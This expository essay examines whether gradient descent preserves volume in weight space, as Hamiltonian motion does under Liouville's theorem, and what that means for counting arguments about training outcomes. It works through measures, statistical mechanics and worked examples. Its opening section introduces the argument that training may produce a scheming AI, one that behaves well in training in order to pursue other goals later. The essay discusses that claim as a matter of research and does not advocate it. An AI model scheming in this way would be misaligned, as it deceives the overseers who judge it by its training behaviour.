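# Liouville's theorem and the contraction of volume under gradient descent

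## Counting outcomes, measures and flows

By Liouville's theorem, a result of classical mechanics, the motion of a closed system preserves volume in the space of its possible states. A set of starting states may stretch and fold, but its volume stays the same. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, does not preserve volume. It adjusts a network's weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes) step by step to lower the loss, a score of the network's errors. Near a minimum of the loss, it squeezes regions of possible weights into smaller volumes. This difference matters for counting arguments, a common way of reasoning about uncertain outcomes, which infer that an outcome will probably have some property because more of the possibilities have it.

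One such argument concludes that training an advanced AI will probably produce a schemer, meaning an AI that behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. The argument's premise is that very many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while far fewer would lead it to behave well for any other reason. Carlsmith (2023) sets out this argument in *Scheming AIs* but has more sympathy for a looser version.

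If goals can vary continuously, there are infinitely many of either kind, so we can't determine which kind is more numerous by counting. Carlsmith grants in a footnote that such a space needs "an actual measure rather than a 'count'". A measure is a rule that assigns a size to sets of possibilities. Length, area and volume are measures, and a probability distribution is a measure whose total size is one.

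Carlsmith adds that a real computer stores each weight with finite precision, so there are finitely many possible settings and a literal count could work. But counting settings also implies a choice of measure. Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which are packed more densely near zero, so the format has as many values between 1/4 and 1/2 as between 1/2 and 1. Counting settings therefore treats those two intervals as equal in size, although the second is twice as long as the first. A format with evenly spaced values would give a different count.

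### Why the choice of measure matters

Suppose an observer knows only that a machine cuts squares with sides between 0 and 1 metre. If the side is uniform on [0,1], meaning that intervals of equal length have equal probability, the probability that the next square has a side below 1/2 is 1/2. But a side below 1/2 means an area below 1/4, so if the area is uniform on [0,1] instead, the probability is 1/4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* uses cubes, where a uniform volume gives a third answer, 1/8, for the same event.

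All of these answers follow from the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when nothing favours one over another. For a die, the rule gives each face a probability of one sixth. On a continuum, every point has probability zero, so the rule has to apply to intervals, and equal intervals of side length correspond to unequal intervals of area. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise the scheming argument partly on this ground.

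In 1889 Joseph Bertrand asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are uniform around the circle, 1/2 if its distance from the centre is uniform, and 1/4 if its midpoint is uniform over the disc. *Liouville Supplemental* (2022) treats these as three coordinate systems on the same space of chords and rewrites the first two uniform distributions in the third system's coordinates, which give the midpoint's position. For instance, chords that are uniform in distance and angle have midpoints concentrated near the centre of the disc, with a density inversely proportional to the distance from it.

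The physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed to repair this by finding the changes that leave a problem essentially the same and requiring the probabilities to stay the same under them. Van Fraassen's chapter *Indifference* (1989) shows that if it makes no difference which point is called zero, ordinary length is the only suitable measure, up to a constant factor. If zero is a natural limit but the unit makes no difference, the only suitable measure is the log-uniform one, which gives the interval from a to b the size log b − log a. This measure reconciles side and area, as long as the intervals don't reach down to zero. For example, a side between 1 and 3 has probability 0.63 of being below 2, and an area between 1 and 9 has the same probability of being below 4.

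The repair fails for a glass holding 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. Applying the log-uniform measure to water's share of the mixture gives a probability of 0.27 that at least half is water, but applying it to the ratio of wine to water gives 0.5. Van Fraassen concludes that symmetry cannot determine probabilities without facts about the process, and that even an unambiguous rule might not match the frequencies found in nature.

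The way a system changes over time can single out a measure, namely one that the change preserves. Motion in a closed mechanical system preserves ordinary volume in position and momentum coordinates, which is one of the main reasons physicists give for using that volume to measure sets of states. Training also moves a network through the space of possible weights, so it might single out a measure in the same way. Whether it does depends on how gradient descent affects volume.

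### Flows and their effect on volume

A mechanical system's *phase space* has one point for every combination of positions and momenta. The phase space of a bead on a straight wire is a plane, with position along one axis and momentum along the other. A model's *parameter space* has one point for every setting of its weights, so the parameter space of a model with two weights is also a plane.

A *flow* maps each starting point to where the dynamics take it after a given time. Under the equation x′ = −x, where x′ is the rate of change of x, a point moves towards zero at a speed equal to its distance from zero. Its position at time t is x₀e⁻ᵗ, where x₀ is the starting point, so the flow for time t multiplies every number by e⁻ᵗ. Chen (2026), in *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, uses this equation, with an adjustable rate, as the simplest case of contraction. Gradient descent on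 the loss x²/2 also follows this equation when the steps are infinitely small.

The *Jacobian* of a flow is the matrix that gives how small changes in the starting point change the end point. For x′ = −x it has a single entry, e⁻ᵗ. In several dimensions the absolute value of its determinant is the volume factor, the ratio of a tiny region's final volume to its initial volume. A map that doubles one coordinate and divides another by three has a volume factor of 2/3.

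*Divergence* is the local rate at which a flow expands volume (positive) or shrinks it (negative). It equals the sum, over all coordinates, of the rate at which each coordinate's velocity changes as that coordinate increases. For x′ = −x, the divergence is −1 everywhere. If one coordinate contracts at rate 2 and another at rate 3, the divergence is −5. When the velocity is a matrix A times the position, as in *Koopman Generative Operators for Efficient Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting* (2026), the divergence is the trace of A, the sum of its diagonal entries.

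The *pushforward* of a distribution of starting points is the distribution of end points after the dynamics run for a time t. If x starts at −1 or 1 with equal probability, the pushforward under x′ = −x puts probability 1/2 on −e⁻ᵗ and 1/2 on e⁻ᵗ. An *invariant measure* is a measure that the dynamics leave unchanged. Length is invariant under x′ = 1 because the flow shifts every interval without changing its length.

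Two formulas tie these ideas together. Write f for the velocity, xₛ for the position at time s, and J for the Jacobian of the flow from time 0 to time t. The log of the volume factor grows at the rate of the divergence along the trajectory:

log |det J| = ∫₀ᵗ div f(xₛ) ds

In one dimension, the velocities of two nearby points differ by the gap between them times the slope of f. The gap therefore grows or shrinks at a relative rate equal to that slope, which is the one-dimensional divergence. With more dimensions, the same result follows from the rule for differentiating a determinant, as in the derivation in *Compressible Generalized Hybrid Monte Carlo* (2014).

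The other formula gives the density at the end point, which is the starting density divided by the volume factor:

pₜ(xₜ) = p₀(x₀) / |det J|

Chen derives it from the conservation of probability. The flow moves the probability in a short interval around x₀ to a new interval without changing its amount, so if the new interval is shorter, the density there must be higher. Combining the two formulas shows that the log of the density along a trajectory falls at exactly the rate of the divergence. *Manifold Density Estimation via Generalized Dequantization* (2021) calls this the "instantaneous change-of-variables formula".

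The density formula applies to changes of coordinates as well as to motion, so it also explains the example of the squares. The map from side s to area s² stretches small intervals near s by a factor of about 2s. Assuming a uniform density of 1 over sides therefore means assuming a density of 1/(2s) over areas, which is higher for small squares than for large ones.

### A worked example

Let x follow x′ = −x from a starting point distributed uniformly on [−1, 1], with density 1/2. The divergence is −1 at every point and time, so its integral up to time t is −t and the volume factor is e⁻ᵗ. This matches the Jacobian computed directly from the solution x(t) = e⁻ᵗx(0). Dividing the starting density by this factor gives a density of eᵗ/2 on [−e⁻ᵗ, e⁻ᵗ].

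By time ln 2 (about 0.69), the interval has shrunk to [−1/2, 1/2] and the density has risen to 1. By time 5, the interval is about [−0.0067, 0.0067] and the density is about 74. The density times the length of the interval is always 1. Over time, the pushforward approaches a point mass at zero, a distribution with all its probability on that single value.

The contraction grows quickly with dimension. If d coordinates all follow the same equation, the divergence is −d and the volume factor is e⁻ᵈᵗ. With a million coordinates, the volume shrinks by a factor of two to the power of one million in the time each coordinate takes to halve.

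The flow shrinks the length of the set of positive points, but the probability that x is positive stays at 1/2 because x never changes sign. In general, the probability of ending in a set equals the starting probability of all the points that flow into it, however much the flow contracts them.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about volume and probability often conflate three questions: whether a flow preserves volume, whether it has any invariant measure, and whether an invariant measure gives the probabilities of outcomes.

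A flow preserves volume if its divergence is zero everywhere. The flow x′ = −x has divergence −1, so it shrinks volume in x. But whether a flow preserves volume depends on the coordinates. If x is restricted to positive numbers and y = log x, then y′ = −1, a steady drift that preserves length in y. Length in y is the log-uniform measure on x, which a count of floating-point settings approximates. A claim that some dynamics preserve or shrink volume is always about volume in particular coordinates, and anyone who wants to draw probabilities from it should justify the choice of coordinates.

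*Does the flow have any invariant measure?* It may have one even if it changes volume. For example, suppose a pack of runners circles a track, each moving at speed 2 + sin θ when at angle θ. The pack spreads out where the speed is rising and bunches up where it is falling, and the divergence, cos θ, is zero at only two points on the track. Yet a density proportional to 1/(2 + sin θ), highest where the running is slow, never changes, because the expansion and contraction cancel over each lap. *Compressible Generalized Hybrid Monte Carlo* covers a broad class of such flows, those whose divergence equals the rate of change of some function K along each trajectory. The volume factor then depends only on the values of K at the two ends of the path, and a density proportional to e⁻ᴷ is invariant.

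No such cancellation occurs for x′ = −x. The log-uniform measure on the positive numbers is invariant, but its total size is infinite, so it cannot be a probability distribution. The only invariant probability distribution is the point mass at zero. The flow shrinks any interval from −r to r towards zero, and under an invariant distribution the shrunken interval must hold as much probability as the original. All the probability in the interval must therefore be at zero, and since r can be as large as one likes, the same holds for the whole line.

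An invariant measure gives the probabilities of outcomes for some motions but not for others. It does for the runner, in the sense that at a random moment of a long run, the runner is on a given stretch with the probability that the invariant density assigns to it, wherever the run began. Suppose instead that a point circles the origin of a plane at a constant rate and a fixed distance. This motion preserves area, and three-quarters of the area of a disc of radius 1 lies more than 1/2 from the centre. But the probability of finding the point in that region is the probability that it started there, which could be anything from zero to one. Area is one of infinitely many measures that this motion preserves, and the motion gives no reason to choose it over the others.

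Invariance also doesn't determine the probability of each outcome when a flow settles down. If a flow has two stable resting points, A and B, then every distribution that puts probability p on A and 1 − p on B is invariant, for any p between 0 and 1. The actual probability of ending at A is the probability of starting at a point that flows to A. In neural network training, the starting probabilities come from the initialization distribution, from which programmers draw the initial weights. Two programmers could train the same model on the same loss with the same algorithm and still have different probabilities of ending at A, because they used different initialization distributions.

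## A gas in a sealed box: motion that preserves volume

A gas in a sealed, insulated box is the standard example of a closed mechanical system. Each molecule has three position coordinates and three momentum coordinates (momentum is mass times velocity), so the phase space of n molecules has 6n dimensions. Nobody can observe the exact state of the gas, but physicists can measure quantities such as pressure and temperature, which are the same for enormous numbers of exact states.

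Statistical mechanics, which connects the two levels, assigns probabilities to regions of phase space. It usually makes a region's probability proportional to its Liouville measure, which is its ordinary volume in position and momentum coordinates. For a thin gas of 100 molecules, this gives a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, that all the molecules are in the left half of the box. Another measure could make the same event likely, so physicists need a reason to prefer the Liouville measure.

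### Hamilton's equations and Liouville's theorem

The Hamiltonian H is the system's energy, written as a function of all the positions q and momenta p. Hamilton's equations give the motion of each position and its matching momentum:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For a particle of mass m with potential energy V(q), the Hamiltonian is p²/2m + V(q). The equations then give the familiar results that velocity is momentum divided by mass and that momentum changes at a rate equal to the force, −V′(q).

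For one position and its momentum, the divergence is:

∂/∂q (∂H/∂p) + ∂/∂p (−∂H/∂q) = ∂²H/∂q∂p − ∂²H/∂p∂q = 0

The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the two terms cancel, and the same happens for every other pair of coordinates. The divergence is therefore zero everywhere and the volume factor is always 1, which is Liouville's theorem. It holds for any number of molecules and any forces between them that come from a Hamiltonian. The density of a probability distribution also stays constant along each trajectory, since it changes only when volume does.

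Frigg and Werndl stress in *Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) that preserving volume is a special feature of Hamilton's equations and that shrinking regions are common under other laws of motion, such as those with friction.

A weight on a spring, or harmonic oscillator, illustrates the theorem. With a mass of 1 and a spring stiffness of 4, the Hamiltonian is p²/2 + 2q², so q changes at rate p and p changes at rate −4q. Each trajectory is an ellipse, twice as tall in momentum as it is wide in position. As *Evolution of Phase Space Probabilities* points out, large and small oscillations take the same time, so all the states in a starting distribution move around the origin together and return to their original places after each period.

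In a quarter of a period, the state (q, p) moves to (p/2, −2q). A square patch of starting states with sides of 0.1 becomes a rectangle 0.05 wide and 0.2 tall. Between those times the patch is a slanted parallelogram, and its area is 0.01 throughout.

When no force acts on a particle, its momentum stays constant. States with higher momentum move ahead of the rest, so a square patch of states shears into an ever longer and thinner parallelogram of the same area. A pendulum's wide swings take longer than its narrow ones, so a patch winds into a spiral.

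### From volume to a distribution at fixed energy

Hamilton's equations also keep the energy constant, so the gas stays on an energy surface, the set of all states with its energy E. This surface has 6n − 1 dimensions and zero volume in the full phase space, so volume alone does not define probabilities on it.

The remedy is to take a thin shell of states with energies between E and E + δE, spread probability over the shell in proportion to volume, and let δE shrink to zero. The limit is the *microcanonical distribution*. The flow maps the shell onto itself and preserves volume within it, so the microcanonical distribution is invariant.

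This distribution is generally not uniform over the surface's area. The shell is thicker where energy changes more slowly with distance, so the probability per unit of area is proportional to 1/|∇H|, where |∇H| is the steepness of the energy function. Werndl (2013) gives the general formula in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*.

For the oscillator with energy 2, the steepness is 2 at the top of the ellipse (q = 0, p = 2) and 4 at its right-hand end (q = 1, p = 0). A short stretch at the top therefore has twice the probability of a stretch of the same length at the right-hand end. The state also moves half as fast at the top, so the probability of each stretch equals the fraction of time the oscillator spends there. The runner on the circular track had an invariant density for the same reason.

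In a 1938 textbook, the physicist Richard Tolman made it a basic postulate of statistical mechanics that equal volumes of phase space have equal probabilities. He argued from Liouville's theorem that mechanics does not tend to concentrate states in particular regions of phase space. But he thought that only agreement with experiment could ultimately justify the postulate, as Myrvold recounts in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics* (2014).

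If motion changed the measure, the count of the same states would change over time. *Evolution of Phase Space Probabilities* describes how Ludwig Boltzmann first used such a measure, defining states by equal steps of energy, and derived the wrong distribution. He got the right one when he used equal steps of position and momentum instead.

In three dimensions, counting a molecule's states by equal steps of energy means weighting volume in momentum space by the inverse of the molecule's speed. Suppose two identical molecules with one unit of energy each collide and leave with 1.8 and 0.2 units. The collision preserves the Liouville measure of a small set of such states, but it multiplies the energy-based measure by 1/√(1.8 × 0.2), or about 1.67. Counting by energy would therefore give five states after the collision for every three before it, even though each later state comes from exactly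 one earlier state.

### What invariance leaves open

Many measures other than Liouville's are also invariant. Werndl gives the extreme example of a system in which nothing moves, so every measure is invariant. For a gas, multiplying the Liouville measure by any positive function of the energy gives another invariant measure, because the energy stays constant along each trajectory. Physicists routinely use one such measure, the canonical distribution, for a gas that exchanges heat with surroundings at temperature T. They obtain it by multiplying the Liouville measure by e^(−H/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant.

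Fixing the energy removes this freedom, since a function of the energy has only one value on an energy surface. But a system may have other conserved quantities. Two uncoupled oscillators, for example, each keep their own energy. If their total energy is fixed, a distribution that gives more probability to states in which the first oscillator has most of the energy is just as invariant as the microcanonical distribution.

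*Ergodicity* rules out such cases. A system is ergodic on its energy surface if, for every division of the surface into two parts with positive measure, some trajectory crosses from one part to the other. In 1931 George Birkhoff proved that almost every trajectory of an ergodic system spends a fraction of its time in each region equal to that region's share of the surface's total measure, in the limit of infinite time. If a region makes up a quarter of the surface, the system spends a quarter of its time there. "Almost every" means that the set of exceptional starting points has measure zero.

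Ergodicity also makes the microcanonical distribution unique among invariant distributions that have a density relative to it. If another invariant distribution has density g, then g must be constant along trajectories, because the flow preserves both distributions. For any number c, no trajectory enters or leaves the set of states where g exceeds c, so by ergodicity this set has measure zero or one. That can hold for every c only if g is constant almost everywhere, so the two distributions are the same.

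The invariant distribution is unique only if we restrict ourselves to distributions with a density. Suppose all the molecules bounce back and forth between two opposite walls at the same speed, along parallel lines far enough apart that they never collide. A distribution spread evenly over this one repeating path is invariant, but the path has microcanonical measure zero.

It is also uncertain how many real systems are ergodic. Werndl cites a 2010 proof by Nándor Simányi that hard spheres are ergodic in a box whose opposite faces connect, so that a sphere leaving through one face re-enters through the other. Much less is known about molecules with more realistic forces, and Myrvold notes that some mechanical systems are provably not ergodic.

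Another difficulty is that Birkhoff's result concerns an infinite run. Some physicists have argued that a laboratory measurement lasts so long compared with molecular motion that it effectively averages over an infinite time. The philosopher Lawrence Sklar replied that instruments would then show only equilibrium values, the steady values that a gas reaches when left alone. But instruments can also measure a gas as it approaches equilibrium.

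### The dispute over the Liouville measure

Itamar Pitowsky, a philosopher of physics, tried to justify the uniform measure by counting, without using dynamics. There are 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones, and Pitowsky gives each the same weight. As n grows without limit, this weighting yields a measure on infinite strings. Each infinite string is the binary expansion of a number between 0 and 1, and under this correspondence the measure on strings becomes ordinary length. Pitowsky argues that other spaces reduce to this case.

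Werndl objects that strings can correspond to numbers in many other ways. For example, if a string is the binary expansion of y, one could assign it the number sin²(πy/2) instead. The same measure on strings then gives the numbers from 0 to 1 the density 1/(π√(x(1 − x))), which is high near 0 and 1 and low in the middle.

This is the invariant density for the *logistic map*, a rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x) at each step. The rule does not preserve ordinary length. If x starts with a uniform distribution, the probability that it is below 1/2 falls from 0.5 to 0.29 after one step. Under the U-shaped distribution, that probability stays at 0.5. The objection succeeds because the space of states is the same whether or not the logistic map acts on it, so the space alone cannot determine the right measure.

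Werndl's own proposal concerns typicality rather than probability, and it combines invariance with a link to the ways experimenters might prepare a system. A typicality measure gives the relative size of sets of states, and a property is typical if the states without it have size zero. Werndl assumes that every realistic starting distribution has a density, because no experimenter is precise enough to produce one that doesn't. Every extended region of phase space must have positive probability under at least one of these distributions. The typicality measure must then give size zero to exactly the sets that have probability zero under all these distributions.

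From these premises Werndl proves that the microcanonical measure is a typicality measure and that any other typicality measure agrees with it about which properties are typical. If the system is ergodic, the microcanonical measure is the only typicality measure. Without ergodicity, however, agreement about sets of size zero is a weak result. The two uniform distributions for the squares, over sides and over areas, assign probability zero to the same sets but different probabilities to most others.

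A looser version of the proposal also treats very small sets as atypical, assuming that a slight shift of a region never changes its probability by much. The bound behind this version applies only to regions smaller than a ball whose radius is the size of the shift, and in 6n dimensions that ball has a minute volume. A very small region can have probability one even when the distribution has a density. For example, if a gas of 100 molecules is certain to start in the left half of its box, its starting distribution can have a density but gives probability one to a region that makes up about 10⁻³⁰ of the available volume.

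In *Probability and Typicality in Deterministic Physics*, Hemmo and Shenker grant that invariance makes a measure simple and elegant, but see no reason why it should help predict or explain what a gas does. Ergodicity doesn't persuade them either, because reading Birkhoff's theorem as a statement about probability requires already assuming that sets of measure zero have probability zero, which the theorem doesn't prove.

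They would base the measure on observed frequencies instead. An experimenter prepares many gases in the left halves of their boxes, removes the partitions, waits, and counts how many end up in each observable condition. The laws of motion carry the set of possible starting states to a set of possible end states. The experimenter looks for a measure that divides this end set among the observable conditions in the same proportions as the observed frequencies. Infinitely many measures meet this condition, and the experimenter chooses among them for simplicity or convenience. The chosen measure "may not even be conserved under the dynamics".

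Werndl accepts this point about starting distributions but not about typicality measures. Werndl argues that a typicality measure counts states, and motion cannot create or destroy states. But on a continuum, a region and the region it moves to always contain equally many points, even if one has twice the volume of the other. Invariance is therefore an extra requirement, and some dynamics, such as the contracting flow x′ = −x, preserve no distribution that has a density.

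Hemmo and Shenker are right that experiments provide the evidence for a measure, but their procedure is incomplete because measures that fit all past frequencies can disagree about a new kind of observation. The frequencies also don't explain why gases prepared in very different ways behave alike.

### Myrvold's parabola gadget

The philosopher Wayne Myrvold looks for that explanation in the dynamics. His *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances* (2010) uses Henri Poincaré's "method of arbitrary functions" to define a notion of chance compatible with deterministic laws. For some systems, very different distributions over starting states lead to nearly the same probabilities later on. For example, two people can disagree about how hard a croupier is likely to spin a roulette wheel and still agree about the probability of red.

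Myrvold illustrates this with an imaginary device called the parabola gadget. Robertson and Franklin (2024) describe it in *Objective Credences, Epistemic Chances, and Explanations of Time Asymmetry*, a review of Myrvold's book *Beyond Chance and Credence*. The gadget is a square with a diagonal and an arch-shaped parabola drawn on it. A ball starts on the diagonal, moves vertically to the parabola, then horizontally back to the diagonal, and repeats. If the square has sides of length 1, a ball at position x moves to 4x(1 − x), so the gadget follows the logistic map. From 0.3, the ball goes to 0.84, then to about 0.54, 0.99 and 0.02.

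Suppose zone A runs from 0.9 to 1 and zone B from 0.4 to 0.6. Any ball in B moves into A at the next step, and so do balls from short stretches on either side of B, so a distribution that stays the same from step to step must give A more probability than B. Applying the principle of indifference to position would instead make the ball twice as likely to be in B, because B is twice as long. The table shows what happens to a uniform starting distribution.

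| Number of steps | Probability of zone A | Probability of zone B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Invariant distribution | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Other starting distributions approach the same U-shaped distribution, and Myrvold shows that several are close to it after only five steps. Even if the only uncertainty comes from a nanometre's shake in the hand that places the ball, the ball is more likely to be in A than in B after 32 steps. Each step roughly doubles small differences on average, and thirty doublings turn a nanometre into about a metre. The square is finite, so the gadget also folds the stretched distribution back over itself, which blends its parts.

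The gadget doesn't preserve length, and the distribution it leads to is far from uniform. The reason to use this distribution is that so many different initial views converge on it. The same reasoning would support the Liouville measure for a gas if the motion of the molecules mixed states in a similar way.

This justification applies more narrowly than indifference would suggest. It requires a starting density that Robertson and Franklin call "not too wiggly", meaning that it doesn't rise and fall sharply over tiny distances, as it would if whoever placed the ball could aim for some minute regions and avoid others. The justification also doesn't support any claim about where the ball starts, and it applies only after enough steps have passed. Myrvold (2014) makes the idea precise by defining an outcome's "epistemic chance" as λ if every reasonable starting distribution, once the dynamics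 have acted on it, gives the outcome a probability within some small tolerance of λ.

The justification also covers only predictions about the future. The basic gadget loses information, because a ball can reach the same position from the left or the right half. Myrvold therefore adds a pointer with a position z between 0 and 1. At each step, z becomes z/2 if the ball was on the left and 1 − z/2 if it was on the right, so the pointer records the ball's past in finer and finer detail. Replacing the true distribution with the smooth invariant one discards this record. That does no harm to predictions of the ball's position, but it gives wrong answers about where the ball has been.

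### Mixing in a gas

By Liouville's theorem, a distribution over the states of an isolated gas can never become exactly microcanonical unless it started that way. If 100 molecules start in the left half of the box, their possible states take up about 10⁻³⁰ of the available volume, and the states they evolve into always take up the same fraction. But the region these states form can stretch into extremely thin filaments that reach almost everywhere. Any part of the energy surface large enough for an instrument to distinguish then contains nearly the same share of the states as it would under the microcanonical distribution.

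This behaviour is called *mixing*, and it is a stronger property than ergodicity. The oscillator is ergodic on its ellipse because it passes through every point, but it doesn't mix. A distribution over a short arc keeps travelling around the ellipse, so the probability of finding the oscillator on the right at any given moment depends on where it started.

If a gas does mix, physicists can use the microcanonical distribution to predict measurements even though it misdescribes the gas. Taken literally, the distribution implies that the gas was almost certainly spread throughout the box an hour ago, even though the experimenter knows it was in the left half. Myrvold therefore treats the distribution as a stand-in for the true one, which is far too complicated to calculate. The principle of indifference doesn't include this restriction, so for a flask of half-melted ice in lukewarm water, it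 implies that the ice probably formed out of lukewarm water a short while ago.

Robertson and Franklin find Myrvold's account of expectations convincing but incomplete as an explanation. They argue that it explains why a reasonable person should expect gases to spread out, but not why they actually do. Myrvold agrees that people's ignorance doesn't make coffee cool, and holds that a full explanation has to show that the dynamics lead most states to equilibrium and that natural processes don't reliably produce the exceptions.

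There are always exceptions, because a gas that has spread out from the left half of its box would gather there again if every molecule's velocity were reversed. By Liouville's theorem, the states that will have every molecule in the left half after a given time have exactly the same volume as the states that have every molecule there now, about 10⁻³⁰ of the total for 100 molecules. To conclude that the gas is very unlikely to be in one of these exceptional states, a physicist must also assume either that the starting distribution gives so small a volume a small probability, or that the molecules' motion mixes well enough for any reasonably smooth starting distribution to give nearly the same predictions.

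## Gradient flow on small loss functions: a bowl, a saddle and two wells

The motion of an isolated gas keeps its energy constant, whereas training lowers a network's loss. Gradient descent does so by moving each weight against the slope of the loss in that weight's direction. *Gradient flow* is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. If L is the loss and x₁, …, x_d are the weights, each weight follows:

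dxᵢ/dt = −∂L/∂xᵢ

The divergence of this flow is:

div = −(∂²L/∂x₁² + … + ∂²L/∂x_d²)

The second derivatives in the brackets are the diagonal entries of the *Hessian*, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss. The divergence of gradient flow is therefore minus the trace of the Hessian. The trace also equals the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions.

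The second derivatives cancel in pairs under Hamilton's equations, but they need not cancel in gradient flow because each velocity depends on the slope in its own direction.

Write T(x) for the trace of the Hessian at x. Integrating the divergence along a trajectory gives the volume factor:

volume factor = exp(−∫₀ᵗ T(xₛ) ds)

*Early Stopping is Nonparametric Variational Inference* (Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams, 2015) uses a version of this formula for small finite steps to estimate how much training has narrowed a distribution over weights.

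### A bowl and a saddle

The oscillator energy from the previous section, p²/2 + 2q², becomes the loss function L = x²/2 + 2y² when we rename p to x and q to y. This loss is a bowl with curvature 1 along x and 4 along y. Over time t, gradient flow multiplies x by e⁻ᵗ and y by e⁻⁴ᵗ, so it multiplies volume by e⁻⁵ᵗ.

Under Hamilton's equations, a square patch with sides of 0.1 kept its area of 0.01. After one unit of time under gradient flow, the same patch is 0.037 wide and 0.0018 tall, and its area has fallen by a factor of about 150. The patch is now 20 times as wide as it is tall because the steeper direction contracts faster. Maclaurin and colleagues observe that gradient descent can squeeze a distribution into thin filaments in this way.

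For a bowl with curvatures λ₁, …, λ_d, gradient flow for time t multiplies volume by exp(−t(λ₁ + … + λ_d)). *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) gives the full Jacobian, which is the matrix exponential of −t times the Hessian. Lengths along a direction with zero curvature do not change. If the bowl has one such direction, it is a trough, and the flow squeezes a patch toward the trough's floor without shortening it along the floor.

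Linear regression has a loss of this kind. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, the trace of the Hessian is the sum of all the squared input values in the data. This trace doesn't depend on the weights, so volume shrinks at the same rate everywhere.

Other losses resemble a bowl only near a minimum. A minimum is *nondegenerate* if all its curvatures are positive. The trace is then positive at the minimum and, if the second derivatives are continuous, in some region around it, so gradient flow shrinks volume there.

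At a saddle, the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. On L = x²/2 − by²/2, with b positive, gradient flow multiplies x by e⁻ᵗ and y by eᵇᵗ, so it multiplies area by e⁽ᵇ⁻¹⁾ᵗ. If b is 3, area grows by a factor of e² (about 7.4) per unit of time. If b is 1/2, area shrinks, and if b is 1, area stays constant because the stretching along y cancels the squeezing along x.

### Two wells

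The loss L = (x² − 1)²/4 has minima at −1 and 1 and a peak between them at 0. Its gradient flow is x′ = x − x³, with divergence 1 − 3x². Short intervals therefore grow where |x| is below 1/√3 (about 0.58) and shrink where it is above.

In one dimension, the volume factor is also a ratio of speeds. Every point passes a given location at the same speed, so a short interval lengthens as it speeds up and shortens as it slows down. The table shows this for a very short interval that starts at 0.1.

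| Time | Position | Divergence | Length relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 2.48 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.07 | 3.88 |
| 3 | 0.90 | −1.41 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 0.98 | −1.90 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −1.99 | 0.05 |

The interval grows almost fourfold before it starts to shrink, and it is still longer than at the start after covering most of the distance to the well. Someone who measured its length only at times 0 and 3 would conclude that training expands volume.

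The flow stretches an interval that straddles the peak. By time 10, the interval from −0.001 to 0.001 covers nearly all of the distance between the wells and is about a thousand times its original length. But about nine-tenths of its points are within 0.1 of a well, so the interval's length is a poor guide to where most of them are.

Gradient flow is certain to contract volume near a nondegenerate minimum, but not over a whole training run. Previous versions of *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II* used a quantity based on the volume factor to measure a network's capacity to learn further tasks, and claimed that further training could never raise this quantity. Okanohara (2026) withdraws that claim.

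Okanohara's counterexample uses two losses in succession. Gradient flow on x²/2 for time ln 2 halves lengths. Gradient flow on −x²/2 for time ln 4 then quadruples them, so every interval ends up twice its original length. A single loss can have a similar effect if its slope flattens and then steepens again. Points bunch up as they slow down on the flat stretch and spread out as they speed up after it.

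The revised paper keeps the conditional result that volume cannot grow during any stage of training that stretches no direction. Gradient flow on a convex loss, one that never curves downwards, meets this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a map that doubles one coordinate and divides another by four stretches a direction but still halves the area.

Okanohara also notes that a smooth flow never reduces volume to zero in finite time, because the volume factor is the exponential of a finite number. After any finite time, one could in principle run gradient flow backwards and recover the starting weights. The collapse onto a minimum is complete only in the limit of infinite time.

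Some network designs rule out expansion almost everywhere. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If only one layer's weights change, the output of such a network changes linearly as long as no unit switches on or off. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (Botev, Ritter and Barber, 2017) shows that the usual losses then never curve downwards within a layer. Each layer's share of the trace is therefore zero or positive, and so is the whole trace, wherever the second derivatives exist.

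The second derivatives don't exist at the kinks where units switch on or off, and volume can grow there. For example, a model with one weight w might output w when w is positive and 0.1w otherwise. If the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, gradient flow moves w to the right at a speed of about 0.1 just below zero and about 1 just above it. A short interval that crosses zero becomes about ten times as long, even though the loss curves upwards on both sides.

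### Which losses preserve volume everywhere?

Gradient flow preserves ordinary volume everywhere only if the trace of the Hessian is zero everywhere. This trace is the Laplacian of the loss, and functions with zero Laplacian are called *harmonic*. The saddle with b = 1 is an example. In one dimension, the only harmonic functions are straight lines.

A harmonic loss has no strict minimum (a point where the loss is lower than at every other point nearby). The average loss over a sphere of radius r around any point changes with r at a rate equal to the average outward slope on the sphere. By the divergence theorem, the total outward slope equals the integral of the Laplacian over the ball inside the sphere, which is zero because the loss is harmonic. The average therefore doesn't depend on r and equals the loss at the centre. But around a strict minimum, the average over a small sphere would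 be higher than the loss at the centre.

Most losses used in practice cannot fall below zero, which restricts them further. Another theorem named after Liouville implies that a harmonic function on the whole of space is constant if it has a lower bound. Gradient flow on a smooth loss with a lower bound therefore preserves volume everywhere only if the loss is constant.

### Where finite invariant measures can sit

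The runner on the circular track had a smooth invariant distribution because expansion and contraction cancelled over each lap. Gradient flow has no laps, since the loss falls along every trajectory:

dL/dt = −|∇L|²

Here ∇L is the gradient, the vector of slopes. The loss stays constant only at *critical points*, where every slope is zero. These include minima, maxima and saddles.

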